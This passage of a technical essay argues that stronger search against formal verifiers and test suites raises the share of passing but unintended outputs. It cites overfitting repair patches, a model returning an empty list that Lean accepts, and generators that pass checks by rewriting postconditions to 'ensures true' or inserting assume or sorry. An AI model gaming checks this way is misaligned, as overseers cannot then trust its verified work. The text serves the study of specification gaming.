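# Why stronger search shifts formally satisfying outputs toward unintended solutions

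## Specifications, formal checks and the argument in outline

Formal verification is the practice of proving, with a machine checking every step, that a program or a piece of mathematics meets a precise written requirement. Engineers apply it to compilers, cryptographic libraries and other software where one missed bug can do serious damage, and language models now write some of the programs and proofs being checked. Unlike a test suite, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers every input. But it covers only the requirement as written, and a program can meet that requirement without doing what its author wanted. According to the argument outlined here, such programs are rare when an ordinary programmer or generator writes the candidates, but become common when a powerful search looks for anything that passes.

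### What a formal check does

A *specification* is a formal statement that an output must satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications to test how well language models write verified programs. It defines a specification as a signature (the function's name and the types of its input and output) and a set of conditions. A precondition restricts the inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition restricts what it may return. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition might be that the list is not empty, and the postcondition that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it.

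A *program verifier*, such as Dafny, derives a list of proof obligations from a program and its specification. These are logical statements that, if all are true, guarantee that every execution satisfies the specification. An automatic solver then tries to prove each obligation. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the obligations into five kinds: postconditions on exit, preconditions at each call, safety (such as not reading past the end of an array), loop invariants, and termination.

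The solver usually needs hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny method that sums the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. Its postcondition is that the sum s equals n(n+1)/2. The programmer supplies a loop invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass, which here is that s = i(i+1)/2 after i steps. Dafny proves that the invariant holds at the start, when both sides are zero, and that each pass preserves it. When the loop stops, i equals n, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

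A *proof assistant* puts more of the work on the user. In Lean, the best-known current example, the user states a theorem and constructs a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes it in *Lean* as both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the theorem can be about numbers or code. For a theorem about code, the specification is the theorem's statement.

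Both tools perform a *formal check*, a procedure that accepts an output exactly when it satisfies the specification. This definition is slightly idealized, because real verifiers also reject correct programs whose invariants are too weak for the solver. That reduces the number of acceptances but adds no false ones. The simplest way to handle these cases is to treat the program and its proof together as the output, so that a correct program with an inadequate proof counts as a failed attempt.

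Tan writes the guarantee as an implication. If the verifier accepts an output o, then

o ⊨ φ_given,

where ⊨ means "satisfies" and φ_given is the specification that the verifier received. Nothing follows about φ_intended, the specification that the author would have written with perfect foresight. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guidance for Lean users, draws the same line between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem statement means. The kernel settles the former and has no bearing on the latter.

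### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of integers, and writes this specification:

for all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that no element of the output be greater than a later one. Merge sort satisfies it, and so does a routine that ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements to compare, so the condition holds vacuously, and a verifier is right to accept the routine. A routine that always returns [1, 2, 3] also passes, because the specification doesn't relate the output to the input.

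A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that each value occurs equally often in both. The empty list then fails for the input [3, 1]. For integers, the two clauses together determine the output, because a collection of integers has only one ascending arrangement. A program that satisfies both clauses can still be bad in other ways, such as taking an hour to sort a thousand numbers, but it cannot return the wrong list.

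Specialists know to include both properties. The specification in Andrew Appel's textbook on verified algorithms, which *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) uses as a case study, requires the result to be sorted and to be a permutation of the input. *VerifyThis 2019* (2020), the report of a program-verification competition, lists the two properties as separate tasks, and the organizers started from an implementation that already had a proof of sortedness. In practice, then, a program can have a proof that its output is sorted without a proof that the output is a permutation of the input.

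Bursuc and colleagues found a close relative of the toy case in their own results. The task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the result to be in order, and also required, for every x:

x is in the result ⇔ (x is in the input and x occurs exactly once in the result).

A language model returned the empty list, and Lean accepted the proof. With an empty result, the left side of the equivalence is false for every x, and the right side is false too because nothing occurs once in an empty list, so the equivalence holds. The clause also accepts other wrong outputs. On the input [5, 3, 5, 2], the right answer is [2, 3, 5], but [3] and [2, 5] also pass. The clause excludes repeated elements and elements that aren't in the input, but it doesn't require any element to be included. The specification's author did relate the output to the input, but incorrectly. *Beyond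 Type-checking* (2026) reproduces a reference specification for the same kind of task that instead requires the output to be a permutation of the deduplicated input. The empty list fails this requirement on any non-empty input.

Many other specifications have similar gaps. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that had to specify pairs of numbers with greatest common divisor 1 but wrote "not both even", which admits the pair (3, 6). *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepts the postcondition `ensures true`, which excludes no return value.

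The *passing set* is the set of outputs that the formal check accepts. An *intended solution* is a member of the passing set that does what the specification's author wanted, and an *unintended output* is a member that does not. Under the ordering clause alone, merge sort is an intended solution and the empty-list routine is an unintended output. A routine that crashes or returns [3, 1] is neither, because it fails the check.

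### How often: the notation

The passing set settles which outputs are possible. How often each turns up depends on who or what writes the drafts. Let γ, the *base distribution*, be the probabilities with which an ordinary, unoptimized generator produces each output. The generator could be a competent programmer with an hour to spare, or a language model that answers once with nothing pushing it toward acceptance. Then write

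- a for the total probability under γ of the intended solutions,
- b for the total probability under γ of the unintended outputs,
- p = a + b for the *pass rate*, the probability that a single draft passes.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Out of a million drafts for the sorting task, let 600,000 be intended solutions, let 6 be unintended outputs that pass, and let the remaining 399,994 fail. That gives a = 0.6, b = 0.000006 and p = 0.600006. Now somebody draws drafts from γ until one passes, and returns that one. The failures drop out, the passing drafts keep their relative proportions, and the probability that the returned draft is unintended is

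b / p = 6 / 600,006 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. This fraction of returned passing outputs that are unintended is the *unintended share*.

The check raised the share of unintended outputs from 6 in a million among all drafts to about 10 in a million among those that passed, because it rejected the ordinary bugs and passed all six unintended outputs. Since p is at most 1, b/p can never be smaller than b. The user is protected in this example because the generator's b is low relative to its a.

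### Checker bugs and altered specifications

Two other failures can also end with a bad program and a green tick, and they need different remedies.

In rare cases, a checker has a bug that makes it accept an output that violates the specification. The natural remedies are independent checkers and proofs about the checker. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) wrote an independent checker for Lean in Lean itself, began proving parts of the kernel correct, and reports that this work has already revealed one soundness bug, which has since been fixed.

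A generator can also pass the check by changing what must be proved. It can rewrite the postcondition as `ensures true`, or tell the tool to assume what it was supposed to prove, using Dafny's `assume` statement or Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues screen submissions for such patterns and block changes to the specification. Ma and colleagues run two audits on every submission. One recovers the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original, and the other searches for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without proving it. For Lean, the Language Reference recommends listing the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes any `sorry`. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool named comparator, which confirms that the theorem proved is the one in a trusted file.

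The empty-list routine passes all of these checks because it leaves the specification unchanged and satisfies it without added assumptions. Tan's definition of "strict success" has the same limit. It requires that the output verifies, that the specification remains intact, and that the output contains no forbidden constructs. In one of his tasks, a packing problem, the postcondition required only a result of at least zero. The model returned 0, which meets all three conditions without solving the problem. Similarly, the Lean Language Reference lists the absence of human error in the trusted theorem statement among the assumptions that remain even after its strictest procedure.

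The argument about search therefore assumes that the check is sound and the specification is fixed in advance. The second assumption excludes systems that let the model write the specification too, because a model that can omit a requirement doesn't need to search for a loophole in it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt one such system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, and 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. The system's design did not call for one, so acceptance meant roughly that the program was well formed and would terminate.

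### The three premises

With a sound check and a fixed specification, the argument runs as follows.

1. The passing set contains unintended outputs.
2. Unintended outputs are rare under γ. A weak search, which looks at a few ordinary drafts and keeps one that passes, therefore seldom returns one. The same goes for *prior-typical search*, meaning any search that returns passing outputs in proportion to their probability under γ.
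3. Stronger search returns unintended outputs more often.

If all three hold, a specification can work well for a long time and then fail when someone applies a better optimizer to it, even though neither the specification nor the check has changed. Its earlier success depended as much on the outputs the generator tended to produce as on the quality of the specification.

The premise that unintended outputs exist is the easiest to support, though it does not hold for every specification. The full sorting specification, for example, admits no wrong list, but many specifications in use are looser. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful outputs by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from their originals. Both figures are shares of specifications, and a weak specification can still receive a good program, so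 neither figure estimates the share of outputs that are unintended. Vempaty and colleagues come closer to such an estimate. In their system, which requires every program to carry a postcondition tied to a separate specification, 11.48% of the verified samples on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. A model wrote those specifications, and the researchers treat the failures as a proxy for specifications that miss the requirement, without claiming to have diagnosed each case.

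Rates of that size are far from 1 in 100,000, which is a reason not to assume the rarity premise without evidence. Whether the premise holds depends on the task, the generator, and what one counts when measuring rarity.

The premise about stronger search does not follow from the other two. If "stronger" only means drawing more drafts from the same γ and returning the first that passes, the unintended share is b/p whatever the budget, and it stays at 1 in 100,000 in the toy example. For the share to rise, some mechanism has to favor unintended outputs beyond their probability under γ. The search might rank passing outputs by a further measure such as speed, and a routine that returns the empty list is faster than any real sort. The task might be so hard that γ almost never produces intended solutions but still produces a trivial loophole. Or reinforcement learning against the verifier might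 shift the generator itself toward whatever passes. These mechanisms work under different conditions, so the premise can be true of one kind of search and false of another. Likewise, a remedy such as quantilization, which samples from the top fraction of γ instead of taking the maximum, may work against one mechanism and do little against another.

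## How rare unintended outputs are, and by which measure

In the toy sorting task, unintended outputs were rare when measured by probability, since 6 out of a million drafts passed without sorting anything. They are not rare when measured by the number of distinct programs. Under the ordering clause alone, a routine can pass by returning any fixed ascending list, so there are unlimited unintended programs, though a programmer who wanted a sort would write almost none of them.

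Some notation relates the two measures. Suppose a search space contains C intended solutions and W unintended outputs. Let s be the average probability under γ of a single intended solution, and t that of a single unintended output. Then a = Cs and b = Wt, so the unintended share is

b / p = Wt / (Cs + Wt).

Unintended outputs make up less than half of returned outputs exactly when s/t is greater than W/C, that is, when the generator favors intended solutions by a larger factor than unintended outputs outnumber them. With one intended solution and 1,000 unintended outputs, a generator that picks uniformly has s = t and an unintended share of 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. With the same passing set, if γ instead gives the intended solution a probability of 0.2 and each unintended output 0.000002, then b is 0.002 and the unintended share is about 1%.

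### Counting the patches that pass

Automated program repair provides actual counts of unintended outputs. A repair tool receives a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test, and looks for an edit (a patch) that makes every test pass. The test suite counts as a formal check, but its specification is very weak because it gives the required outputs for only a finite list of inputs. A patch that passes every test but leaves the program wrong on other inputs is an unintended output, which repair researchers call an "overfitting" patch.

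*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied 69 defects in eight large open-source programs using SPR and Prophet, two tools that search the same candidate patches in different orders. Both tools locate suspicious statements by comparing failing and passing test runs, then apply small edits, such as tightening the condition of an `if` or swapping one variable for another.

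The researchers varied the search space in three ways. They let the tools edit the first 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 suspicious statements. They switched on or off an extension that allows conditions with `<`, `>` and comparisons between two expressions. Without it, conditions can only test whether an expression equals a constant. They also switched on or off a second extension that allows richer replacement expressions. This gives 16 configurations. The baseline uses 200 statements and neither extension.

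For 45 of the 69 defects, no configuration contained a correct patch, so a = 0 and any patch that passed would have been unintended. For the other 24, the researchers ran both tools in every configuration for up to 12 hours per run and inspected the patches that passed. Most of these defects had zero or one correct patch in any space, and none had more than four. Wrong patches that passed were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones, except in the php interpreter, where they were tens of times as common.

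At the baseline, SPR found 2,558 passing patches outside php, of which 8 were correct. For php it found 197, of which 15 were correct. The ratio of wrong to correct patches (W/C) is therefore about 320 outside php and 12 for php. Long and Rinard attribute this difference to php's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while the other programs have 12 to 773. The comparison is between different projects and isn't a controlled experiment, but the explanation is plausible, and for three php defects only correct patches passed the tests.

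### The same candidates in a different order

The baseline space contains a correct patch for 19 defects. SPR tries candidates in an order set by hand-written rules, starting with edits that change only a branch condition. Prophet uses a statistical model trained on human developers' past patches and tries the highest-scoring candidates first. Each tool returns the first patch that passes the tests, without considering a secondary objective such as speed. The first passing patch was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both tools used the same candidates and tests, so the difference comes from the order.

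Long and Rinard also modeled a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per defect and stops at a correct one. Outside php, this developer would find a correct patch for 5 defects in Prophet's order and 4 in SPR's, but for an average of only 2.1 and 2.7 if the same patches came in random order. For php the order hardly matters, with correct patches found for 11 and 10 defects in the tools' orders and 10.4 and 9.1 in random order. Knowledge of what human patches look like therefore helped most outside php, where the tests were weakest.

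Prophet returns the highest-scoring patch that passes, whereas prior-typical search returns passing patches in proportion to their probability, so Prophet's 15 out of 19 doesn't imply an unintended share of 4/19. Suppose the passing patches are one correct patch with probability 0.01 and 1,000 wrong ones with probability 0.0001 each. Ranking them by probability always puts the correct patch first, but drawing patches until one passes returns a wrong one 91% of the time, because the wrong patches have a combined probability of 0.1. Prophet's success is therefore good evidence that s is larger than t, but it doesn't show that b is small.

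### Why larger spaces repaired fewer defects

A larger space can contain correct patches for more defects, and the largest covers all 24, yet both tools repaired fewer. The table adds the php and non-php counts that Long and Rinard report separately, and includes only defects with a correct patch in the space. A defect is "correct" if the first passing patch was correct, "blocked" if a wrong patch passed first, and "timeout" if no patch passed within 12 hours.

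| Statements | Extensions | Defects with a correct patch in the space | SPR: correct / blocked / timeout | Prophet: correct / blocked / timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 16 | 9 / 6 / 1 | 12 / 3 / 1 |
| 100 | conditions | 16 | 9 / 7 / 0 | 9 / 7 / 0 |
| 100 | replacements | 16 | 9 / 7 / 0 | 13 / 3 / 0 |
| 100 | both | 16 | 9 / 7 / 0 | 9 / 7 / 0 |
| 200 | none (baseline) | 19 | 11 / 7 / 1 | 15 / 4 / 0 |
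| 200 | conditions | 19 | 11 / 7 / 1 | 11 / 8 / 0 |
| 200 | replacements | 20 | 11 / 7 / 2 | 15 / 4 / 1 |
| 200 | both | 20 | 11 / 7 / 2 | 11 / 8 / 1 |
| 300 | none | 19 | 9 / 9 / 1 | 14 / 5 / 0 |
| 300 | conditions | 21 | 9 / 10 / 2 | 10 / 10 / 1 |
| 300 | replacements | 21 | 9 / 10 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 1 |
| 300 | both | 23 | 9 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 11 / 2 |
| 2,000 | none | 20 | 7 / 7 / 6 | 11 / 5 / 4 |
| 2,000 | conditions | 22 | 7 / 8 / 7 | 7 / 9 / 6 |
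| 2,000 | replacements | 22 | 7 / 9 / 6 | 9 / 7 / 6 |
| 2,000 | both | 24 | 7 / 9 / 8 | 6 / 11 / 7 |

Long and Rinard name two causes. Testing extra candidates takes time, and the tool may find extra wrong patches that pass the tests before it finds the correct one. Only the second matters for the argument about search, since a tool that runs out of time returns nothing.

For Prophet, two rows separate the causes almost completely. Adding only the richer conditions to the baseline reduces correct results from 15 to 11 and raises blocked ones from 4 to 8, while no defect times out. The tool finds 11,415 passing patches instead of 2,849, but only 19 of them are correct, down from 25. Raising only the baseline's limit, to 2,000 statements, also reduces correct results to 11, but four defects time out and only one more is blocked.

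SPR, by contrast, does no worse with the richer conditions at 200 statements, and its losses at 2,000 come mostly from timeouts. So whether extra unintended candidates do harm depends on where the tool ranks them. The designers widened the range of candidates for both tools but did not make either optimize harder. Prophet's model, which favors patches that look human-written, did not reliably rank correct patches ahead of the added unintended ones.

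### Weak search and prior-typical search

A search can be weak, examining candidates with little guidance and keeping whatever passes, without being prior-typical. GenProg, an older repair tool, uses a genetic algorithm, but earlier research found that it did no better than random search on some of the same benchmarks. RSRepair picks its edits at random. Both tools still produced mostly unintended outputs. According to a re-examination that Long and Rinard cite, 5 of GenProg's 110 passing patches were correct, as were 4 of the 44 analyzed from RSRepair and 3 of 27 from a third tool, AE.

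Most of the passing patches deleted functionality. Usually the bug is in code that the failing test exercises but few of the passing tests do. Deleting that code makes every test pass, but the program loses a feature. Kali, a tool that only removes functionality, performed at least as well as the more elaborate tools.

A competent programmer fixing a crash seldom deletes the feature that crashed, so a deletion has low probability under a γ that describes programmers. A tool that generates edits mechanically proposes a deletion almost at once. If GenProg's own proposals served as γ, the unintended share would be about 95% with hardly any optimization. Whether unintended outputs are rare therefore depends on the generator. A weak search produces them about as often as its generator does, and quantilization is likewise only as safe as its γ.

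Adding at most two tests per defect stopped GenProg from producing any patches other than its five correct ones. A slightly better check catches deletions because they are crude.

### Learned patch generators

Language models trained on human code should be closer to the programmer's γ, and newer counts partly support this. In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) assembled patches for Java bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of real defects, under controlled budgets. Ten traditional tools had produced 129 correct and 690 overfitting patches, a W/C of 5.3. RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair, had produced 63 correct and 107 overfitting patches, a W/C of 1.7. Wrong patches still outnumber correct ones, but Long and Rinard's factor of hundreds seems to reflect their tools and test suites rather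 than program repair in general.

These figures still count distinct patches, because Williams and colleagues removed duplicates. If a model writes the right patch ten times and a wrong one once, deduplication leaves one of each, even though only 1/11 of the outputs were unintended. How often a model repeats a patch is informative. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) compared a learned patch selector with a rule that picks the patch the model generated most often. The learned selector did better on Defects4J, but the rule outperformed it on two other benchmarks.

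The lowest figure, 4%, comes from *The Art of Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025). The researchers ran several versions of three language models, with at most ten patches per bug, and inspected 3,298 of more than 9,000 passing patches by hand. Of those, 131 were overfitting. This figure is closer to b/p than a deduplicated count, but not exactly b/p, because the models used beam search, which keeps the highest-probability outputs rather than sampling. Easy bugs also contribute more passing patches to the pool than hard ones. Some of the Defects4J fixes may have been in the training data, a risk the researchers acknowledge and try to offset with a newer benchmark.

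How rare unintended outputs are depends at least as much on the task as on the generator. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four open models from 2023 or 2024 on several collections of bugs. On small student assignments in Java, DeepSeek-Coder passed the tests for 127 bugs and had a correct patch for 125 of them. On BugsCpp, which contains bugs from real C and C++ projects, it passed the tests for 27 and had a correct patch for 6. Across all four models, 98% to 100% of the bugs with passing patches had a correct one on the Java assignments, compared with 6% to 25% on BugsCpp. This measure is lenient because a bug counts as repaired if any of its passing patches is correct.

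Pass rates for more recent models are available, but they aren't split into a and b. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), which includes GPT-5, 21.0% to 55.9% of repair attempts produce passing patches, depending on the model and the prompt. For illustration only, multiplying a pass rate of 0.4 by the 4% from Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues would give b = 0.016, compared with the 0.000006 assumed in the toy example.

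Labeling errors probably push some of these estimates too high. Evaluators often count a passing patch as incorrect when nobody has reviewed it. Archived test results can also be wrong. Nafis looked for verbatim copies of the developer's own fix, which must pass, and found that one large archive recorded 10.7% of them as failing. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced such copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies and 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's as failing. An evaluation that relies on these records underestimates a, and so overestimates the unintended share, by an amount that differs between models. Still, reducing 4% to 1 in 100,000 would take an enormous amount of mislabeling.

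### Spurious candidates in program synthesis

Program synthesis allows a more exact treatment of counting. In *syntax-guided synthesis*, the user supplies a logical specification and a grammar that defines the expressions the answer may use. Many tools work in rounds. A learner proposes an expression that agrees with all the examples so far. A verifier then either proves that the expression meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next round.

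Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019), in *Overfitting in Synthesis*, call a candidate spurious if it agrees with the examples but violates the specification. The examples correspond to the flawed check, and the full specification corresponds to the author's intention. Unlike a repair tool, the synthesizer has access to the intention through the verifier, so a spurious candidate requires an extra round of synthesis instead of ending up in the user's program.

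For a problem S and a set of examples Z, they define the potential for overfitting, Ω(S, Z), as the number of expressions in the grammar that agree with Z but do not satisfy S. They prove that Ω can never fall when the grammar grows, because every spurious expression in the smaller grammar is also in the larger one.

Suppose there are three possible inputs and the output is 0 or 1, which allows eight functions. The target is the function that always returns 0, and the only example maps the first input to 0. A grammar with just the two constant functions has Ω = 0. A grammar with one expression for each of the eight functions has Ω = 3, because four of them fit the example and only one of those is the target.

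Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns how many examples a learner needs. Let X be the set of inputs and Y the set of outputs, both finite, and allow the learner m examples, with m smaller than the number of inputs. If the grammar can express more than

Σᵢ₌₀ᵐ |X|! · |Y|ⁱ / (|X| − i)!

different functions, then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve with m examples. The sum is the number of possible sequences of at most m examples. The learners in the theorem are deterministic, so each sequence leads to one candidate, and a learner with more functions than sequences must miss some. In the tiny example with m = 1, there are 1 + 3 · 2 = 7 sequences and eight functions.

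These theorems support the first premise more than the second. Ω counts spurious expressions without weighting them by how likely a learner is to propose them. A larger grammar may also add satisfying expressions, so the unintended share can rise or fall.

The experiments by Padhi and colleagues include a benchmark, fib_19, in which a tool has to find a loop invariant for a short program. LoopInvGen, the tool they examined most closely, failed with the smallest of six grammars because that grammar cannot express a suitable invariant. With the next grammar, which adds inequalities, it took 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds. It took 57 rounds with each of the following two grammars and 76 with the fifth. With the largest, which permits arbitrary integer arithmetic, it took 88 rounds and 68 seconds. The 57-round and 88-round runs ended with the same invariant. Before reaching it with the largest grammar,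 LoopInvGen produced candidates with clauses such as y(m − 1) = m, which fit the examples so far but have no evident connection to what the loop does.

fib_19 is a favorable case for the overfitting story, though. Across 180 benchmarks, the researchers compared successful runs of the same problem with different grammars, and the larger grammar was slower in 65% of the pairs. In 67% of those slowdowns the number of rounds didn't change, so the likely cause was simply that there were more expressions to go through. Rounds increased in 27% and decreased in 6%. As with SPR, most of the cost of a larger space was time.

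The remedy they propose also partly resembles Prophet. They keep the large grammar but run the same tool on several grammars in parallel, from the smallest to the largest, and take the first solution. Failures then tended to become less common as the largest permitted grammar grew. All the spurious expressions were still available, but a run on a smaller grammar could now find a solution before the tool had worked through them.

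### From test suites to formal specifications

The numbers from program repair don't carry over directly to formal specifications, because the gaps in a test suite are the inputs it omits, not the properties it fails to require. The full sorting specification excludes every wrong output, but no finite test suite can do this for a routine that accepts lists of any length.

*The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is a structural consequence of undecidability whenever tests have to replace an unavailable full specification. If that is right, it strengthens the first premise for test suites and incomplete specifications. The argument doesn't apply to complete specifications, and an undecidability result gives no estimate of b.

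The kind of output that gets through does seem to carry over. A patch that deletes the crashing feature and a sorting routine that returns the empty list both do less than the author wanted, and both pass because the check doesn't test for the missing work. Such outputs are short, and a mechanical search finds them easily. For a language model, the nearest available figures are still the hidden-test failure rates of 11% to 15% from Vempaty and colleagues, between the 4% from Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues and RepairLLaMA's 63%. A model also wrote those specifications, so the rates may overstate how often programs exploit a carefully written one.

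## What makes a search stronger, and why more samples alone do not change the odds

A programmer whose verifier keeps rejecting drafts can search harder in several ways, and "stronger search" can mean any of them:

- More draws: ask the same generator for a thousand drafts instead of ten, and return the first that passes.
- A larger output space: let the generator use constructions it could not use before, like the richer conditions in Long and Rinard's repair experiments.
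- Reasoning about the check: have the generator read the specification and work out what would satisfy it.
- Training on the check's verdicts: adjust the generator so that it produces outputs like the ones that passed more often.
- Selection by a secondary objective: collect several passing outputs and keep the fastest or the shortest.

The simplest way to strengthen a search is to draw more samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems. Yet on any single task, drawing more samples does not change the share of solutions that are unintended.

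### Three measures of strength

A small invented example is enough to compare the usual measures. Suppose the specification for a sorting routine has only the ordering clause, and the generator produces

- merge sort with probability 0.23,
- bubble sort, which is slow but correct, with probability 0.01,
- the empty-list routine with probability 0.01,
- something that fails the check with probability 0.75.

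Then a = 0.24, b = 0.01 and p = 0.25, and the unintended share is 0.01/0.25 = 4%.

The *selection cost* is log₂(1/p), here 2 bits. It is a special case of a measure that Yudkowsky (2008) proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He ranks outcomes by preference, finds the probability that an unoptimized process would do at least as well as the outcome achieved, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. If the only preference is for passing, all passing outputs tie and the result is log₂(1/p). A pass rate of one in a million gives a selection cost of about 20 bits.

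One reader objected that this measure doesn't include the number of trials. A search that stopped after 4 drafts gets the same score as one that generated 4,000 if both return a passing output. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure effort, but for the present question the relevant fact is that both searches hit the same target.

The score also depends on the choice of base distribution. Yudkowsky points out that a solution people find obvious scores low if the baseline already includes a person's abilities. A sorting routine is extremely improbable as a string of random characters, but it scored only 0.74 bits in the earlier toy example, where a competent generator passed 60% of the time. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, likewise assumes a default distribution that describes what happens without the optimizer.

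Two other measures compare the whole distribution of returned outputs, q, with γ. The *largest density ratio* is the maximum of q(x)/γ(x) over all outputs x, so it records the biggest boost that the search gives to any output. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages the logarithm of the same ratio over the outputs that the search returns:

KL(q‖γ) = Σₓ q(x) log₂(q(x)/γ(x)).

The table applies both of them to five searches in the sorting example. The search labelled "Up to 4 draws" returns the first draft that passes, or a failed draft if all four fail.

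| Search | Merge sort | Bubble sort | Empty list | Fails | Largest ratio | KL (bits) | Unintended share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Up to 4 draws | 0.629 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.316 | 2.73 | 0.60 | 4% |
| Draws until one passes | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4% |
| Always bubble sort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 6.64 | 0% |
| Always the empty list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 6.64 | 100% |

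When a search draws samples until one passes, the measures agree. The largest ratio is 1/p = 4, and the KL divergence is its logarithm, which is the selection cost. The last two rows have identical scores but opposite results. The measures show how far a search has moved from γ, but not whether it moved toward what the author wanted.

KL divergence can also stay small when the probability of a rare output changes greatly. Suppose a search raises the probability of one output from one in a million to one in a hundred and scales everything else down slightly. The largest density ratio is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.12 bits, a fifth of the figure for up to 4 draws in the table. The density ratio is therefore more informative for rare unintended outputs, and the guarantee for quantilization depends on it.

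The same tools show that drawing more samples changes little once one has passed. Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, since the chance that an output appears in n draws is at most n times its base probability. The bounds in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, give the same limit. Researchers had often taken the KL divergence of best-of-n to be log(n) − (n − 1)/n, which grows without limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a pass/fail score with a pass rate of one half, where the divergence never exceeds 1 bit. In the sorting example, the divergence never exceeds 2 bits, while the old formula gives 8.5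 bits at n = 1,000.

### Drawing until something passes

The share stays at 4% in the first three rows of the table for a general reason. For the search to return an unintended output on draw k, the first k − 1 drafts must all fail, with probability (1 − p)^(k−1), and draft k must be an unintended output, with probability b. Adding this up over every k gives

b + (1 − p)b + (1 − p)²b + … = b/p = b/(a + b).

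With a limit of n draws, the sum stops after n terms:

P(unintended output within n draws) = (b/(a + b)) · (1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ).

The probability of an intended solution is the same expression with a instead of b in the numerator. Both probabilities contain the factor 1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ, the probability that at least one sample passes, so this factor cancels from the share.

| Limit on draws | Intended solution | Unintended output | Nothing passes | Unintended share |
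|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 1.0% | 75.0% | 4% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 2.7% | 31.6% | 4% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4% |
| none | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 4% |

Someone who runs this task a thousand times will get about 10 unintended programs if each run is limited to one draw, and about 40 if there is no limit. The number of intended programs also quadruples, so the odds stay the same. An organization that counts only the unintended programs could easily conclude that heavier sampling had made its specification less reliable.

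A long enough search will eventually come across a loophole. The chance that at least one unintended output appears in n draws is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. With b = 0.000006, as in the earlier toy example, a million draws give a 99.8% chance. But by then the pool also contains around 600,000 intended solutions, so a search that returns the first passing output, or picks one at random, is no more likely to return the loophole than before. The loophole becomes a danger when the search selects among passing outputs in a way that favors it.

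*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reaches the same result from Bayes' theorem. If α is the probability that a sample is correct and ε is the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect one, the chance that an accepted sample is wrong is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε),

and the number of samples doesn't appear in it.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that resampling can't raise accuracy above 1 − b/p, whatever the budget, because it can't reduce the share of false positives. They drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task from models of varying ability and checked them with the benchmark's ordinary tests. They then used the much larger test suite of HumanEval+ to decide which passing programs were right. For several weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

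One of their results looks at first like a refutation. The false positive rate rose as they allowed more attempts. The rates in question pool many tasks, though, and their explanation is that a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later successes come from harder tasks where false positives are more common. Another of their findings supports this explanation. When they charged four points for a false positive and awarded one for a correct program, the best budget was at most five attempts for all four models in that comparison. A single task can't produce such an optimum. Its expected score with a limit of n draws is

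((a − 4b)/(a + b)) · (1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ),

and the sign of this never changes with n, so the best budget is either zero or unlimited.

### Rewarding a pass while staying close to γ

Resampling is a crude form of search, so one might expect a real optimizer to behave differently. A standard objective for tuning language models rewards a high score and charges for distance from the original model. Let C(x) be 1 if x passes and 0 if it fails. The optimizer then chooses the distribution q that maximizes

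Σₓ q(x)C(x) − β · KL(q‖γ),

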